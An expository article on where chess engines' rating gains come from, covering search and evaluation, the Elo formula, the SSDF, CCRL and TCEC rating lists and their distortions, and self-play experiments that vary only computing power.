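# Where the rating gains of game engines and other specialised AI systems come from

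## How an engine plays and what an Elo rating means

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves in chess, usually by searching ahead through possible continuations and scoring the positions it reaches. Engines have gained strength for decades and are still improving. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* dates the first computer ratings above 2200, roughly the level of a human master, to the early 1980s. A machine named Hitech passed 2400 in 1988, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the best engines now have ratings far above 3000. Stockfish, a free and open-source engine, has led the field for several years. Its developers measured a gain of up to 44 points for version 19, released in September 2026, over version 18.

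Programmers and researchers credit this progress to faster computers, better algorithms, automated testing and open-source code, but they disagree about how much each contributed. The same dispute exists for programs that play Go, shogi and Hex and for programs that solve mathematical problems, though chess has the longest record. Judging each factor's contribution requires some knowledge of how an engine uses a computer and what a rating point measures.

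### Search and evaluation

No computer can play chess by working out every line to the end. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves. That gives about a thousand possibilities for one move by White and one reply by Black, and about 10^120 for a game of 40 moves. A machine that checked one variation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Shannon therefore proposed a program that would look only a few moves ahead and then estimate which side stood better.

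An evaluation function makes that estimate. Shannon's example adds up each side's pieces (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn), subtracts half a point for each weak pawn of certain kinds, and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. It then subtracts Black's total from White's. The king counts 200, so that no other advantage can outweigh its loss. For decades, later programmers kept this general form but added many more terms and tuned the weights by experiment. Many engines now use a neural network instead.

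The continuations form a tree. A node is one position in the tree, and a ply is one move by one side. In Shannon's example, White has three moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each, so the search ends in nine positions. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, which leaves White with a score of +1 after A, −7 after B and −6 after C, so the program plays A. Programmers call this procedure minimax, and it works the same way at any depth.

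Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same choice with less work. Suppose the program has finished with A, which guarantees +1, and the first reply to B that it examines scores −7. White can get at most −7 from B, so the other two replies cannot change the decision and the program skips them. If it also examines the −6 reply to C first, it scores five positions instead of nine. In a deeper tree, the program keeps two bounds, alpha and beta, which record what each side can already guarantee elsewhere. It abandons a line as soon as the score falls outside them.

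The saving grows quickly with depth. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, gives the smallest number of final positions that alpha-beta must score in a tree with W moves at every node and a depth of D ply:

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

The brackets mean rounding D/2 up and down. For Shannon's tree, with W = 3 and D = 2, the formula gives the five positions just counted. For chess, Marsland uses an average of 35 moves per position. A full search to six ply then ends in about 1.84 billion positions, and the smallest alpha-beta search ends in 85,749, about 21,000 times fewer on the same machine. The program gets the full reduction only if it examines the best move first at every node. Engines therefore try captures early, along with moves that refuted similar lines. They also store results in a table to avoid repeating work when a different order of moves leads to the same position.

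A program must also choose where to stop searching. If it stops just after White captures a queen, a count of the pieces puts White a queen ahead, even if Black is about to recapture. Engines therefore follow captures and other forcing moves past the normal depth until the position is quiet.

Programs can reduce the search further, but unlike alpha-beta, these methods can miss the best move. Regan describes two that he credits with much of the gain from software. With late move reductions, the program takes the moves that ranked low in an earlier pass and searches them to a smaller depth than the others. Null-move search lets one side pass, and if that side still stands well enough after its opponent has moved twice in a row, the program stops searching that line. Marsland warned in 1986 against discarding unpromising moves outright, a related practice that he considered unreliable.

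Such shortcuts lower the effective branching factor, the number by which the count of visited nodes multiplies with each extra ply. Regan puts it at about 6 for alpha-beta with well-ordered moves, and under 2 with late move reductions. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Playing Strength*, search time is roughly proportional to the number of nodes visited, so the gain from a faster computer depends on the program it runs. Doubling the computer's speed adds about 0.4 ply at a branching factor of 6 and a whole ply at a factor of 2. These gains in depth are not equivalent, because an extra ply in the heavily reduced search covers fewer of the possible moves.

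### The Elo formula

The physicist Arpad Elo designed the rating system that the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960 and FIDE, the World Chess Federation, in 1970. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, defines it as a numerical system that converts rating differences into scoring probabilities and back. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by D points, the expected score per game, in the form that FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) uses, is

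E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

| Rating gap D | 10^(−D/400) | Expected score | Points expected from 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.944 | 0.514 | 514 |
| 100 | 0.562 | 0.640 | 640 |
| 400 | 0.100 | 0.909 | 909 |

The number 400 is a convention. The notes for the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) trace it to the American federation's earlier habit of grouping players into classes 200 points wide. Elo wanted a player rated one class above an opponent to score about 75 per cent, and with 400 in the formula, a 200-point gap gives 76 per cent.

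Testers mostly use the formula in reverse. A program that scores a share s of the points in a match has a rating lead of D = 400 × log10(s/(1 − s)), so a score of 55 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 35 rating points. When rating gaps are added, the ratios s/(1 − s) multiply, so the ratio is 1.78 for a gap of 100 rating points, 1.78 × 1.78 = 3.16 for 200, and 10 for 400.

Elo based his own tables on the normal distribution, which gives slightly different values from the logistic formula at wide rating gaps. For a gap of 400 points, the official table in the FIDE (2023) regulations still gives an expected score of 0.92, while the formula gives 0.909.

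An expected score differs from a chance of winning because many games end in draws. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, examined nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2900 and found that evenly matched engines drew between 46 and 84 per cent of the time, more often at higher ratings. If one engine is rated 100 points above another and 60 per cent of their games are drawn, the stronger engine wins 34 per cent and loses 6 per cent. With the same rating gap and no draws, it would win 64 per cent and lose 36 per cent.

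Berg also found that White scored about 0.05 points per game more than the formula predicts, an advantage equal to about 39 rating points. Engines with a large rating lead also did better than predicted, whereas among human players the weaker side does better than predicted. The rating gap measured in a direct match between two distant versions of an engine may therefore differ from the sum of the gaps between successive versions.

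### Why only differences count

A rating pool is a set of players who have played one another, directly or through common opponents. Their results determine the differences between their ratings, but not how high the ratings are overall. Elo used 2000 for a strong club player because chess federations already did, and he wrote that other numbers would have worked as well. He compared the scale to Celsius and Fahrenheit, on which differences are meaningful but ratios are not.

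Elo predictions depend only on the difference between two ratings, so "twice the rating" has no meaning. If one player is rated 3000 and another 1500, adding 1000 to every rating in the pool changes their ratio from 2 to 1.6, but the gap is still 1500 and every prediction stays the same. Ratings from separate pools cannot be meaningfully subtracted either, because all the ratings in one pool could be shifted without changing any prediction within it. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 came from games against people. Regan points out that games between computers do not connect to the human system, so a 3600 rating on a list of engines does not put an engine 718 points above Carlsen.

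Ratings need adjusting even within one pool of players. FIDE acknowledges that results between its players had stopped matching those predicted by its own table, and in March 2024 it compressed the whole scale to correct this. The correction changed some players' ratings without any change in how well they played.

Elo ratings may also have a ceiling. Regan supposes that a strong engine could draw some fraction of its games against any opponent, even a perfect one. If that fraction is one half, the perfect opponent scores at most 75 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of 191 points, and no program can gain a larger lead by playing that engine. Near such a ceiling, the yearly gain in Elo would shrink even if programmers kept finding improvements at the same rate.

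### Three uses of computation

Playing compute is the computation an engine uses to choose its moves in a game. More playing compute lets the engine visit more nodes per move. Better software can reduce the amount needed. For example, the developers of Stockfish reported that version 17 analyses games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality.

Training compute is the computation used to fit an engine's neural network, including generating the games the network learns from. The engine needs none of it during play. For Stockfish 15.1, the developers combined a new network design with training data from Fischer random chess, a variant with shuffled starting positions, and reported gains of up to 50 points in the most shuffled form of that variant.

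Programmers use testing compute to run games, and decide from the results whether to keep a proposed change. For Stockfish, volunteers supply this compute through a network called Fishtest. Testing takes a lot of compute because single changes have small effects, which take many games to detect. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1638* (2026) records a change to Stockfish's search that passed its test at short time limits after 434,784 games, with 111,417 wins, 110,528 losses and the rest drawn. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of about 0.7 points.

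Cheaper processors lower the cost of playing, training and testing. An owner who buys a faster computer immediately gets more playing compute. Developers can use the same processors to train longer and run more test games, which later gives the owner a better program. Anyone who compares two versions of the program on one machine will count this effect of better hardware as a software gain.

### What it would take to divide the credit

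Progress may come from four sources. Computing power, in the narrow sense, raises strength by letting an engine search more nodes in the same time. Algorithmic ideas make better use of each node or, like alpha-beta pruning, avoid visiting some nodes. Testing separates small improvements from changes that have no effect or do harm. Shared code lets programmers build on one another's work; Stockfish began in 2008 as a modified copy of Glaurung, an open-source engine by Tord Romstad. Regan remarks that games provide a fixed measure of progress, but that how programmers achieve it is a "free-for-all".

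These causes overlap, as Stockfish 12 illustrates. In *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, Doggers reported a 130-point gain for the first release with a neural evaluation. The idea for the design, known as NNUE, came from programmers of shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. The network needed compute for training, since an untrained network's scores are worthless. It also had to pass automated tests, because a more elaborate evaluation takes longer to compute and leaves time for fewer nodes, and only games can show whether the trade-off makes the engine stronger. If the idea, the compute and the testing were each indispensable, removing any one of them would have eliminated the full 130 points, so contributions measured this way would add up to 390.

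A claim that something caused a rating gain is a claim about what the rating would have been without it. Suppose an old program gains 200 points when it moves from an old machine to a new one. A new program is 300 points stronger than the old program when both run on the old machine. On the new machine, the new program is 600 points above where the old program started. The hardware then contributed 200 points if measured with the old program, or 300 if measured with the new one. The software contributed 300 points on the old machine, or 400 on the new one. Each figure is correct for its own comparison, and they differ because 100 of the 600 points appear only when both changes are made.

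Regan cites a match in which a current engine on a smartphone soundly beat an engine ten years older running on hardware fifty times as fast. For that pair, ten years of software development outweighed a fiftyfold advantage in playing compute. The match does not show how the newer engine became so strong, because its developers had both ten more years of published ideas to draw on and faster machines for testing their changes. Running a finished engine on a slower machine is easy, but nobody can repeat the ten years of development using only slow machines, so the strength of the engine that would have resulted has to be inferred from indirect evidence.

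## Rating lists, engine tournaments and their distortions

Most statements about how fast chess engines have improved are based on rating lists, which small groups of volunteers compile by playing engines against one another. The organisers decide which engines meet, on what machines, with how much time and from which opening positions, and each of these decisions affects the ratings.

### The Swedish list

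The longest record comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, or SSDF, which published ratings from 1984 until the end of 2023. Members played the games at home on their own computers. In a Q&A from about 1995, SSDF said it accepted no results from outsiders or from people with a commercial interest in computer chess. Each side had two hours for 40 moves, and a normal match lasted 20 games. Every program used its own opening library, and matches between PC programs always used two machines so that each program could think during its opponent's turn. Some programmers tuned their libraries to beat particular rivals. The testers disliked this but did not ban it. They paired new programs with a wide range of opponents, including old ones that the programmers had probably not prepared for.

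Each entry on the list was a program running on a particular machine, such as Genius 3.0 on a 90 MHz Pentium. Its rating was calculated from its score and the average rating of its opponents. Genius was rated 2440, +54/−49, which meant a 95 per cent probability that its true rating lay between 2391 and 2494. On a list of 60 entries, about three will have true ratings outside their stated ranges. Mephisto Polgar was one. It entered at 2057 ± 57 after 94 games and had fallen to 1973 ± 17 after 1,693.

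Such errors do not average out in a series that records only each year's leader. A program is more likely to top the list if luck has raised its score, so leaders tend to lose points as they play more games. In early 1994, SSDF looked at 28 programs that had joined since late 1991. Half had lost points, and most of those had high ratings. The association attributed this to chance, but the selection of lucky leaders would produce the same pattern. A later case is Leela Chess Zero, an engine with a large neural network that runs on a graphics card. Its newest version entered the list at 3610 after 297 games (*The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05*, 2023). Seven months later, *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023), the final list, gave it 3586 after 600 games. Stockfish 16 came second with 3582 and a margin of error of +50/−48, so the games did not settle which of the two was stronger.

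SSDF members also arranged several hundred tournament games between computers and people to set the overall level of the list. Chess Programming Wiki's *SSDF* records six reductions in that level between 1985 and 1989, totalling more than 180 points. By the end of the 1990s the level again looked too high. Laight (1999), in *Chess Tiger*, asked how that program could be rated 2696 when only 11 people had a higher FIDE rating. In 2000, SSDF lowered every computer's rating by 100 points because the ratings at the top of the list were too high compared with people's.

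The usual table of yearly leaders also applies this reduction to earlier years, so it has no artificial drop in 2000. It gives Chess Tiger 2594 for 1999, about 100 points less than the rating Laight saw at the time. But anyone who subtracts a rating in a list printed in the 1990s from a later one gets a gain that is 100 points too small.

In *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, Tomic (2000) argued that the gaps between programs were wrong as well, with the best programs rated too high and the weakest too low when measured against people. He proposed replacing the 400 in the Elo formula with a number between 200 and 300. With 250, a score of 75 per cent would correspond to a lead of 119 points instead of 191. SSDF could in principle have used results against people to correct the gaps as well as the overall level of the ratings, but it changed only the level. Programs soon became too strong for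 most human opponents, which left little chance to recalibrate this way again.

### CCRL and TCEC

The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) date from 2005. *Caissa 1.18 64-bit 1CPU and 4CPU Gauntlets for CCRL 40/15* (Banks, 2024) reproduces the main list's heading, which gives the testing conditions. By May 2024, 26 testers had run 1,872,606 games between 3,814 programs. The testers do not let engines think during the opponent's turn, and they take openings of up to 12 moves from general books, so an engine gets no benefit from a library tuned against its rivals. Each side has the equivalent of 15 minutes for 40 moves on an Intel i7-4770K, a desktop processor from 2013.

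Testers with faster machines shorten the thinking time to compensate. They set the correction by timing Stockfish 10, as Banks explains in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (15th August)*. CCRL thus tries to hold playing compute constant, while the Swedish testers moved to faster machines every few years. The correction is exact only for Stockfish 10, which had a handwritten evaluation function. An engine with a neural network may speed up by a different factor on a newer processor and so get more or less computation than intended.

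At each update, the testers recompute every rating from all the games with a program called Bayeselo, so the rating of an unchanged engine can move. CCRL also runs a blitz list, on which each side has two minutes plus one second per move. In March 2024, Stockfish 16 on eight processors had 3804 on that list, according to figures that a user named Jouni copied into *CCRL 40/15, 2m1s and FRC 40/2 lists updated (02-03-2024)* (2024). In May 2026, the newer Stockfish 17.1, also on eight processors, led the list with 3792 ± 10 (CCRL, 2026). Stockfish had not become weaker in the meantime. The two ratings come from separate calculations and can't be meaningfully compared, and the same is true of Stockfish 16's 3804 at CCRL and its 3582 in Sweden.

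The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) began in 2010. Engines advance through a league to a final match, in recent seasons of 100 games, and play each opening twice, once with each colour. Games last several hours, which limits how many can be played. In 2026 each side had 120 minutes plus 12 seconds per move. In 2023, Stockfish beat Leela 58–42 in one final and 52–48 in the next. By the Elo formula, its lead shrank from 56 points to 14. But if 70 per cent of games end in draws, a 100-game match has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 37 points either way, so the gap between the engines may not have changed.

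### The long trend

The top rating on the Swedish list rose from 1631 in 1984 to 3573 in 2020, a gain of 1942 points, or about 54 a year. The following table shows part of this series alongside the ratings of the best single-processor engine on CCRL's 40/15 list, as given in rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year*. The two columns use different scales, so only changes within a column are meaningful.

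| Year | Leader of the Swedish list | Best single-processor engine on CCRL 40/15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2902 | 2921 |
| 2007 | 2935 | 2964 |
| 2008 | 3238 | 3051 |
| 2013 | 3241 | 3169 |
| 2016 | 3366 | 3301 |
| 2017 | 3406 | 3352 |
| 2021 | 3578 | 3506 |

Comparisons over a longer span on CCRL are safer when both ratings come from the same edition of the list. Banks made such a comparison in December 2024, in *Progress over the last 18 years*. Spike 1.1, which won CCRL's first amateur championship in 2006, was then rated 2690 on the one-processor list, 950 points below Stockfish 17. Another contributor to the discussion put the gain at over 1,100 points on CEGT, a rival list whose testers calculate ratings with a different statistical program, Ordo.

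Stockfish still leads CCRL's 40/15 list, with about 3650 points in November 2026. Banks's comparison implies about 3640 in late 2024. Both figures use the same list and time limit, but the 2026 figure is reported without a processor count, and the testers recomputed the scale many times between the two dates. The ten-point difference is therefore not evidence of either progress or stagnation.

### Self-play

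Stockfish's developers measure its progress with self-play ratings, which are rating gaps found by playing versions of the same engine against each other. By this measure, Stockfish gained 631 points from version 3 in 2013 to version 13 in 2021. On CCRL, where each version plays many other engines, the gap between the same two versions was 379 points, or 40 per cent less.

Two versions of an engine share most of their search and evaluation. The newer one finds nearly everything the older one does, and more, so its advantage shows in game after game. An unrelated engine has different strengths and will sometimes win points that the older version could not. Tomic used a similar argument to explain why rating gaps between programs looked too wide compared with human ratings. He compared improvements to steps. Two steps in one direction leave two players two units apart, but if each step may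 go in either of two perpendicular directions, the average distance is 1.80 units, and with three directions it is 1.71. This is only an analogy, since nobody has measured the directions in which engines differ, but it predicts that similar players will show wider gaps.

Self-play explains only part of the missing 252 points, because the developers' matches and CCRL's also differ in time limits, openings and statistics. There is also no fixed rate for converting self-play gains into rating-list gains. Stockfish's developers announced version 15 as 36 points stronger than version 14. On the blitz list of March 2024, version 15 stood 15 points above version 14.1, which had come out between the two. Multiplying self-play gains by 0.6 would give the right answer for versions 3 to 13 but would be unreliable elsewhere.

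### Draws and unbalanced openings

Draws narrow the rating gaps between the strongest engines, as in Regan's argument about a ceiling. An engine that wins one game in ten against its predecessor and draws the rest leads by only 35 points, however much better its moves are in the drawn games. In TCEC's tenth season, in 2017, Stockfish lost no games but missed the final because it had won too few against weaker engines.

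The blitz figures that Jouni copied show how ratings are compressed at the top of a list. Five Stockfish releases on eight processors, from 14.1 to 16.1, were within 22 points of one another and out of release order, with the newest, 16.1, in fourth place. Across the whole CCRL blitz list in 2026, only 45.9 per cent of games ended in draws, because most pairings involve weaker engines. The compression therefore most affects the best engines, which are the ones shown in a chart of yearly leaders.

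Testers responded by choosing openings that favour one side. That side starts close to winning, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. The engines then play the same opening again with colours reversed, so that neither benefits overall. Stockfish's developers adopted this method for their own tests.

An invented example shows how the choice of openings affects the rating gap between two engines. From balanced openings, engine A beats engine B in 5 per cent of games and draws the rest. It scores 52.5 per cent, a lead of 17 rating points. The same engines then play from positions that favour White. A wins 60 per cent of its games with White, B wins 40 per cent of its games with White, and the rest are draws. A scores 80 per cent with White and 30 per cent with Black, or 55 per cent overall, so its lead doubles to 35 points.

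Testers can also count each pair of games as one result. If the two games in a pair are independent, A outscores B in 36 per cent of pairs (a win with White and a draw with Black), B outscores A in 16 per cent, and the rest are level. This gives A a 60 per cent share and a 70-point lead. The same two engines can therefore be 17, 35 or 70 points apart. NCM's *Dev Builds » 20260131-1146* (2026), on the Next Chess Move site, has separate columns for "Standard Elo" and "Gamepair Elo" for this reason. Release announcements often include results for game pairs too. Stockfish 15, for example, won nine times as many pairs as it lost against Stockfish 14.

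Ed Schröder, who wrote the engine Rebel, published a 3,000-game match between Stockfish 18 and Leela in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*. Draws made up 73.2 per cent. White won 731 games and Black only 73, so colour decided most of the other games. Stockfish won 422 games and lost 382, a lead of about 5 rating points. On a list by the tester Stefan Pohl, who uses openings that favour one side, Stockfish 17.1 stood 101 points above a recent Leela. Stockfish led by 56 and then 14 points in the TCEC finals of 2023, while Leela was 4 points ahead on the last Swedish list. The versions and machines also differed, so openings do not explain the whole spread, but any figure for the gap between these two engines has to be given with the test that produced it.

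Rating gains from before and after the change of openings also can't be meaningfully added together, because the points differ in size. Adding them makes later progress look faster than it would have on the old openings. Dann Corbit, a contributor to the discussion that Banks began, regretted that Pohl's site no longer measured regular chess strength. The new tests still show which engine is better, and with fewer games, but they measure how well an engine wins or saves lopsided positions, which seldom arise when both engines play well from the usual starting position.

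### The jump of 2008

In 2008 the top rating on the Swedish list rose by 303 points, from 2935 to 3238. Over the previous 23 years it had risen by about 57 points a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the top ratings from 1984 to 2018 as a linear trend and looks for years in which ratings rose faster than that trend. It finds no jump equal to ten years of normal progress. The largest, in 2008, was equal to about four years, because 303 points is a little over five years' gain at the earlier rate and one year's gain was expected anyway.

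Both the leading program and its hardware changed between 2007 and 2008, from Rybka 2.3.1 on a 1.2 GHz Athlon with 256 MB of memory to Deep Rybka 3, a multiprocessor version, on a four-core Intel Q6600 with 2 GB. The Swedish testers kept results from the old machines in the pool, so the ratings included the new machine's advantage. If they had moved every program to the new machine and discarded the old results, the ratings need not have risen at all. Alex Brunetti argued more generally, in the discussion with Banks and Corbit, that faster hardware for everybody leaves the differences between programs much as they were.

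AI Impacts quotes an attempt by the researcher Katja Grace to separate the effect of the new machine from that of the new program. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points at that time. CCRL and CEGT also recorded large rises for Rybka 3, although their hardware had not changed, and the Swedish jump exceeded theirs by roughly 120 points. She concluded that the machine and the program had each produced a large jump. By this reckoning, about 180 of the 303 points came from Rybka 3.

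CCRL's single-processor figures attribute less of the gain to the program. The best rating on that list rose by 87 points in 2008, which would leave 216 of the 303 points for the new machine. The two estimates treat the extra cores differently. A program that cannot use four cores gains only from the faster chip, but Deep Rybka could use all four. That feature had no value on the old machine, so some of the 303 points required both the new program and the new machine. The size and timing of the jump are artefacts of the Swedish list, but Rybka 3 was a real advance, and its gain appears on lists that did not change their hardware.

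From 2008 to 2013 the top rating on the Swedish list rose by only 3 points, while CCRL's rose by 118. Rybka 4 still led the Swedish list in 2011 and 2012, although the engine Houdini had taken first place on CCRL. A list includes only the programs its testers run, so it may show a change of leader late or not at all.

Later changes of machine had smaller effects on the leader. In 2017 the Swedish testers moved to an eight-core AMD Ryzen 7 1800X, and the top rating rose by only 40 points. Yet the new machine was clearly better. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* puts the engine Arasan 23.4 at 3524 points on the Ryzen and 3439 on the Q6600, a difference of 85, though from only 160 and 361 games respectively. The Swedish list also shows software progress wherever the machine stayed the same. In ChessBase's *fritz tops the computer lists again* (2002), Thoralf Karlsson, then SSDF's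 chairman, reported that several programs had gained 50 to 100 points in almost three years on the same hardware.

### Rebel 6 against Stockfish 13

Large gaps between old and new programs raise another difficulty. Rebel was among the strongest programs of the 1990s, and its author later adapted version 6 to the interface that modern engines use. In a test on a modern server, Rebel 6 played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, which dates from 2021. Each program had one processor core, 128 MB of memory and a minute for 40 moves plus 0.6 seconds per move. Rebel drew 18 games and won none.

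Its 18 draws are worth 9 points, while Stockfish scored 1,902. The gap is therefore

D = 400 × log10(1902/9) = 400 × 2.325 ≈ 930

The published result was 941 ± 63, from a slightly different calculation.

The estimated rating gap depends entirely on the 18 draws. One more or one fewer would move it by about 10 points. In a match of the same length between two equal engines, turning a loss into a draw would move the estimate by less than a fifth of a point. If Rebel's true chance of a draw is 18 in 1,911, repeated matches would usually produce between 10 and 27 draws. Ten draws would give a gap of about 1,030 points, and 27 would give about 860. An earlier run of 1,000 games had no draws, and the formula gives no finite gap for a score of zero.

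Rebel had White in all 18 drawn games, so its games with Black alone also give an infinite rating gap. Different openings could easily have doubled or halved the number of draws, and each doubling at this end of the scale reduces the gap by 120 points.

The choice of curve matters even more. Elo's own tables use a normal curve, with a standard deviation of about 283 points for the difference between two performances. A score of 0.47 per cent lies 2.6 standard deviations below the middle of that curve, which makes the gap about 734 points, almost 200 less than the logistic formula gives. Nothing in the match result shows which curve is right. The Swedish testers' rule was that matches between programs more than 400 points apart are meaningless.

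A tester can avoid the problem by placing engines of intermediate strength between the two and adding up the smaller gaps, each of which can then be measured from enough wins and losses. However, the errors accumulate along the chain, and if the intermediate engines are versions of one program, self-play also inflates the total. To draw a conclusion about hardware from the Rebel result, one must also combine Stockfish's CCRL rating with a Swedish rating for Rebel from 1996, which predates the 100-point reduction of 2000.

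### What a rising series can establish

From 2006 to 2021, the top rating on the Swedish list rose by 676 points, and the top single-processor rating on CCRL's list rose by 585. Only the Swedish testers moved to faster machines, but the difference of 91 points is too small to be the contribution of hardware. The average program gained 120 points around the 2008 change of machine, and Arasan was 85 points stronger on the 2017 machine than on its predecessor. The two lists also differ in opponents, openings, time limits and statistics, which can easily hide or imitate a hardware effect of this size.

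In CCRL's series, which holds playing compute roughly constant, newer programs beat older ones by a wide margin, so faster playing hardware cannot fully explain the stronger play. The Swedish series shows that programs and machines together became much stronger over almost four decades. Neither series shows how much of the gain came from machines and how much from programs, and neither separates the effect of new ideas from that of the training, testing and shared code behind the newer programs.

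## Experiments that change only the computing power

On a rating list, the programs, their opponents and sometimes the machines all change over the years. A simpler experiment changes only the amount of computation. Two copies of one engine play a match, and one copy gets more time, more nodes per move or a greater search depth. Everything else is the same, so the favoured copy's lead measures how much the extra computation helps that engine. Testers usually express the result as Elo per doubling, the rating an engine gains from twice the playing compute.

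A time handicap comes closest to measuring what a faster computer provides, but small delays can distort the results in very fast games. Limiting the number of nodes avoids this problem. A depth handicap is harder to convert into computation because the computation needed for an extra ply depends on the engine's effective branching factor. Heinz (2000) points out in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* that "fixed depth" rarely means that every line has the same length. Most programs apply the limit to the main search but still extend some lines and shorten others.

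The size of the table of stored positions also affects the result, and Heinz insists that it be the same for both copies. Stockfish's developers measured this effect for version 15.1. When each side had 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, cutting the table from 64 MB to 1 MB lowered the rating by 48 points. In games four times as long, cutting it from 256 MB to 1 MB lowered the rating by 95 points. An experiment with too small a table will therefore understate the value of longer thinking.

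### Belle and the rule of 100 points

The computer scientist Ken Thompson ran the first matches of this kind in the late 1970s with Belle, a chess machine he built with Joe Condon. Belle began as ordinary software that searched 200 positions a second. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, special-purpose circuits had raised its speed to about 160,000 positions a second by 1981.

In the first experiment, Belle played 20-game matches against a copy that searched one ply deeper, starting with 3 ply against 4 and ending with 7 against 8. The 3-ply version scored 4 points out of 20, and the 4-ply version scored 5½ against the 5-ply version. The Elo formula converts these scores to rating gaps of 241 and 168 points. The gain averaged 246 points per ply over the five matches. In the second experiment, every version from 4 to 9 ply played 20 games against every other, 300 games in all, and the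 gain averaged 217 points per ply.

Monty Newborn had compared programs' speeds with their tournament results and suggested that doubling the speed of a brute-force program adds 100 points to its rating. Condon and Thompson assumed a branching factor of 5.5, so that searching one ply deeper requires log2(5.5) = 2.46 doublings of speed. Newborn's rule then predicts about 246 points per ply, the same as the average in the first experiment. The second experiment averaged 88 points per doubling, below the rule's 100. Condon and Thompson reported that the rule held at 4 to 6 ply but that ratings grew more slowly than predicted at greater depths.

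Twenty games are too few to establish such a decline. Heinz estimates the standard error of a score s over n games as √(s(1 − s)/n). For the 5-ply version's 14½ points out of 20, that is 0.10, which gives a 95 per cent range of 0.53 to 0.92. The true gap could be anywhere from 20 to about 430 rating points, so the results are consistent with steady, rising or falling gains per ply.

Other programmers repeated the experiment over the next fifteen years. The chess machine Hitech gained 195 points per ply, while Lotech, a version of it with much of the chess knowledge removed, gained 232. A parallel program called Zugzwang gained 109 points per doubling over nine doublings, with no sign of a decline. In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) reported that a program that searched one ply deeper generally scored roughly 80 per cent. They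 believed that returns did diminish in chess, as they do in Othello and checkers, but that the programs' frequent mistakes and very long games hid the effect. Heinz was not convinced. He reanalysed the earlier matches, most of which had fewer than 100 games, and concluded that none could settle the question. He calculated that doing so would take at least 1,000 games per match.

### Fritz 6 and Houdini 3

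Heinz then ran longer matches with Fritz 6, a leading commercial program, on ordinary PCs. Haworth's *Self-Play* gives the final results of these matches, each of 3,000 games.

| Depth in ply | Wins for the deeper side | Draws | Losses | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
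| 9 against 8 | 47.8% | 41.2% | 11.1% | 134 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.7% | 48.4% | 9.9% | 115 |
| 11 against 10 | 37.5% | 50.8% | 11.7% | 92 |
| 12 against 11 | 35.3% | 53.1% | 11.6% | 84 |

Heinz had treated each draw as half a win and half a loss, which overstates the statistical error. Haworth corrected this and compared every second match in the series, in case odd and even depths behave differently. He found with more than 99.9 per cent confidence that the deeper side's score fell as depth increased. The deeper side won less often and drew more, but it did not lose more often.

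The most detailed series is for Houdini 3, an engine from the early 2010s. In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos set a fixed number of nodes per move and doubled it twelve times, with about 1,000 to 5,000 games at each step. The table omits four of the steps.

| Nodes per move before doubling | Games | Draws | Wins per loss | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5,000 | 16% | 11.0 | 303 |
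| 4,000 | 5,000 | 18% | 9.9 | 280 |
| 32,000 | 4,997 | 33% | 5.8 | 179 |
| 128,000 | 1,998 | 43% | 4.7 | 136 |
| 512,000 | 1,999 | 51% | 4.8 | 115 |
| 1,024,000 | 999 | 57% | 4.1 | 93 |
| 2,048,000 | 999 | 61% | 3.6 | 79 |
| 4,096,000 | 1,000 | 64% | 4.1 | 78 |

The twelve doublings added 1,998 points in total, an average of 167 each, but the last doubling added less than half that average. The gains in the last two rows, 79 and 78 points, each have a 95 per cent margin of error of about 13 points, so the decline may have continued even though the two figures are nearly equal.

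Laskos fitted a curve to the gains and extended it to slower games. The curve implied a gain of about 55 points per doubling when each side has 40 minutes for 40 moves, and about 45 when each has two hours. Adding up the gains from infinitely many further doublings put a perfect player about 1,700 points above Houdini 3 on CCRL's list. He also offered a rule of thumb that a doubling from N nodes per move adds about 18,100/(ln N)² points. Another forum member, Ajedrecista, used this rule to add up the doublings and got only about 1,400. Both curves fit the measured gains well, and the 300-point difference comes entirely from levels of computation at which nobody had played any games.

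### Stockfish 8 and the error on 100 games

Michael Hippke estimated how strong Stockfish 8 would be on old hardware in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. He started with a fast machine searching 17.5 million nodes per move and halved the thinking time twelve times. The first four halvings lowered the engine's rating by 14, 20, 28 and 35 points, and the last lowered it by 335.

The 14 points come from a match of 100 games, in which the side with more time must have scored about 52 per cent. Haworth's formula for the variance of one game is s(1 − s) − d/4, where s is that side's score and d is the share of draws. Hippke does not report the share of draws, but 70 per cent is plausible for a strong engine playing itself. The variance is then 0.2496 − 0.175 = 0.0746, so the standard error over 100 games is 0.273/√100, or 0.027. This gives a 95 per cent margin of 0.054, or about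 37 rating points, so the doubling could be worth anything from −23 to +51 points. With 85 per cent draws the margin would still be 26 points. Stockfish's developers typically use tens of thousands of games to measure rating differences accurately at this level.

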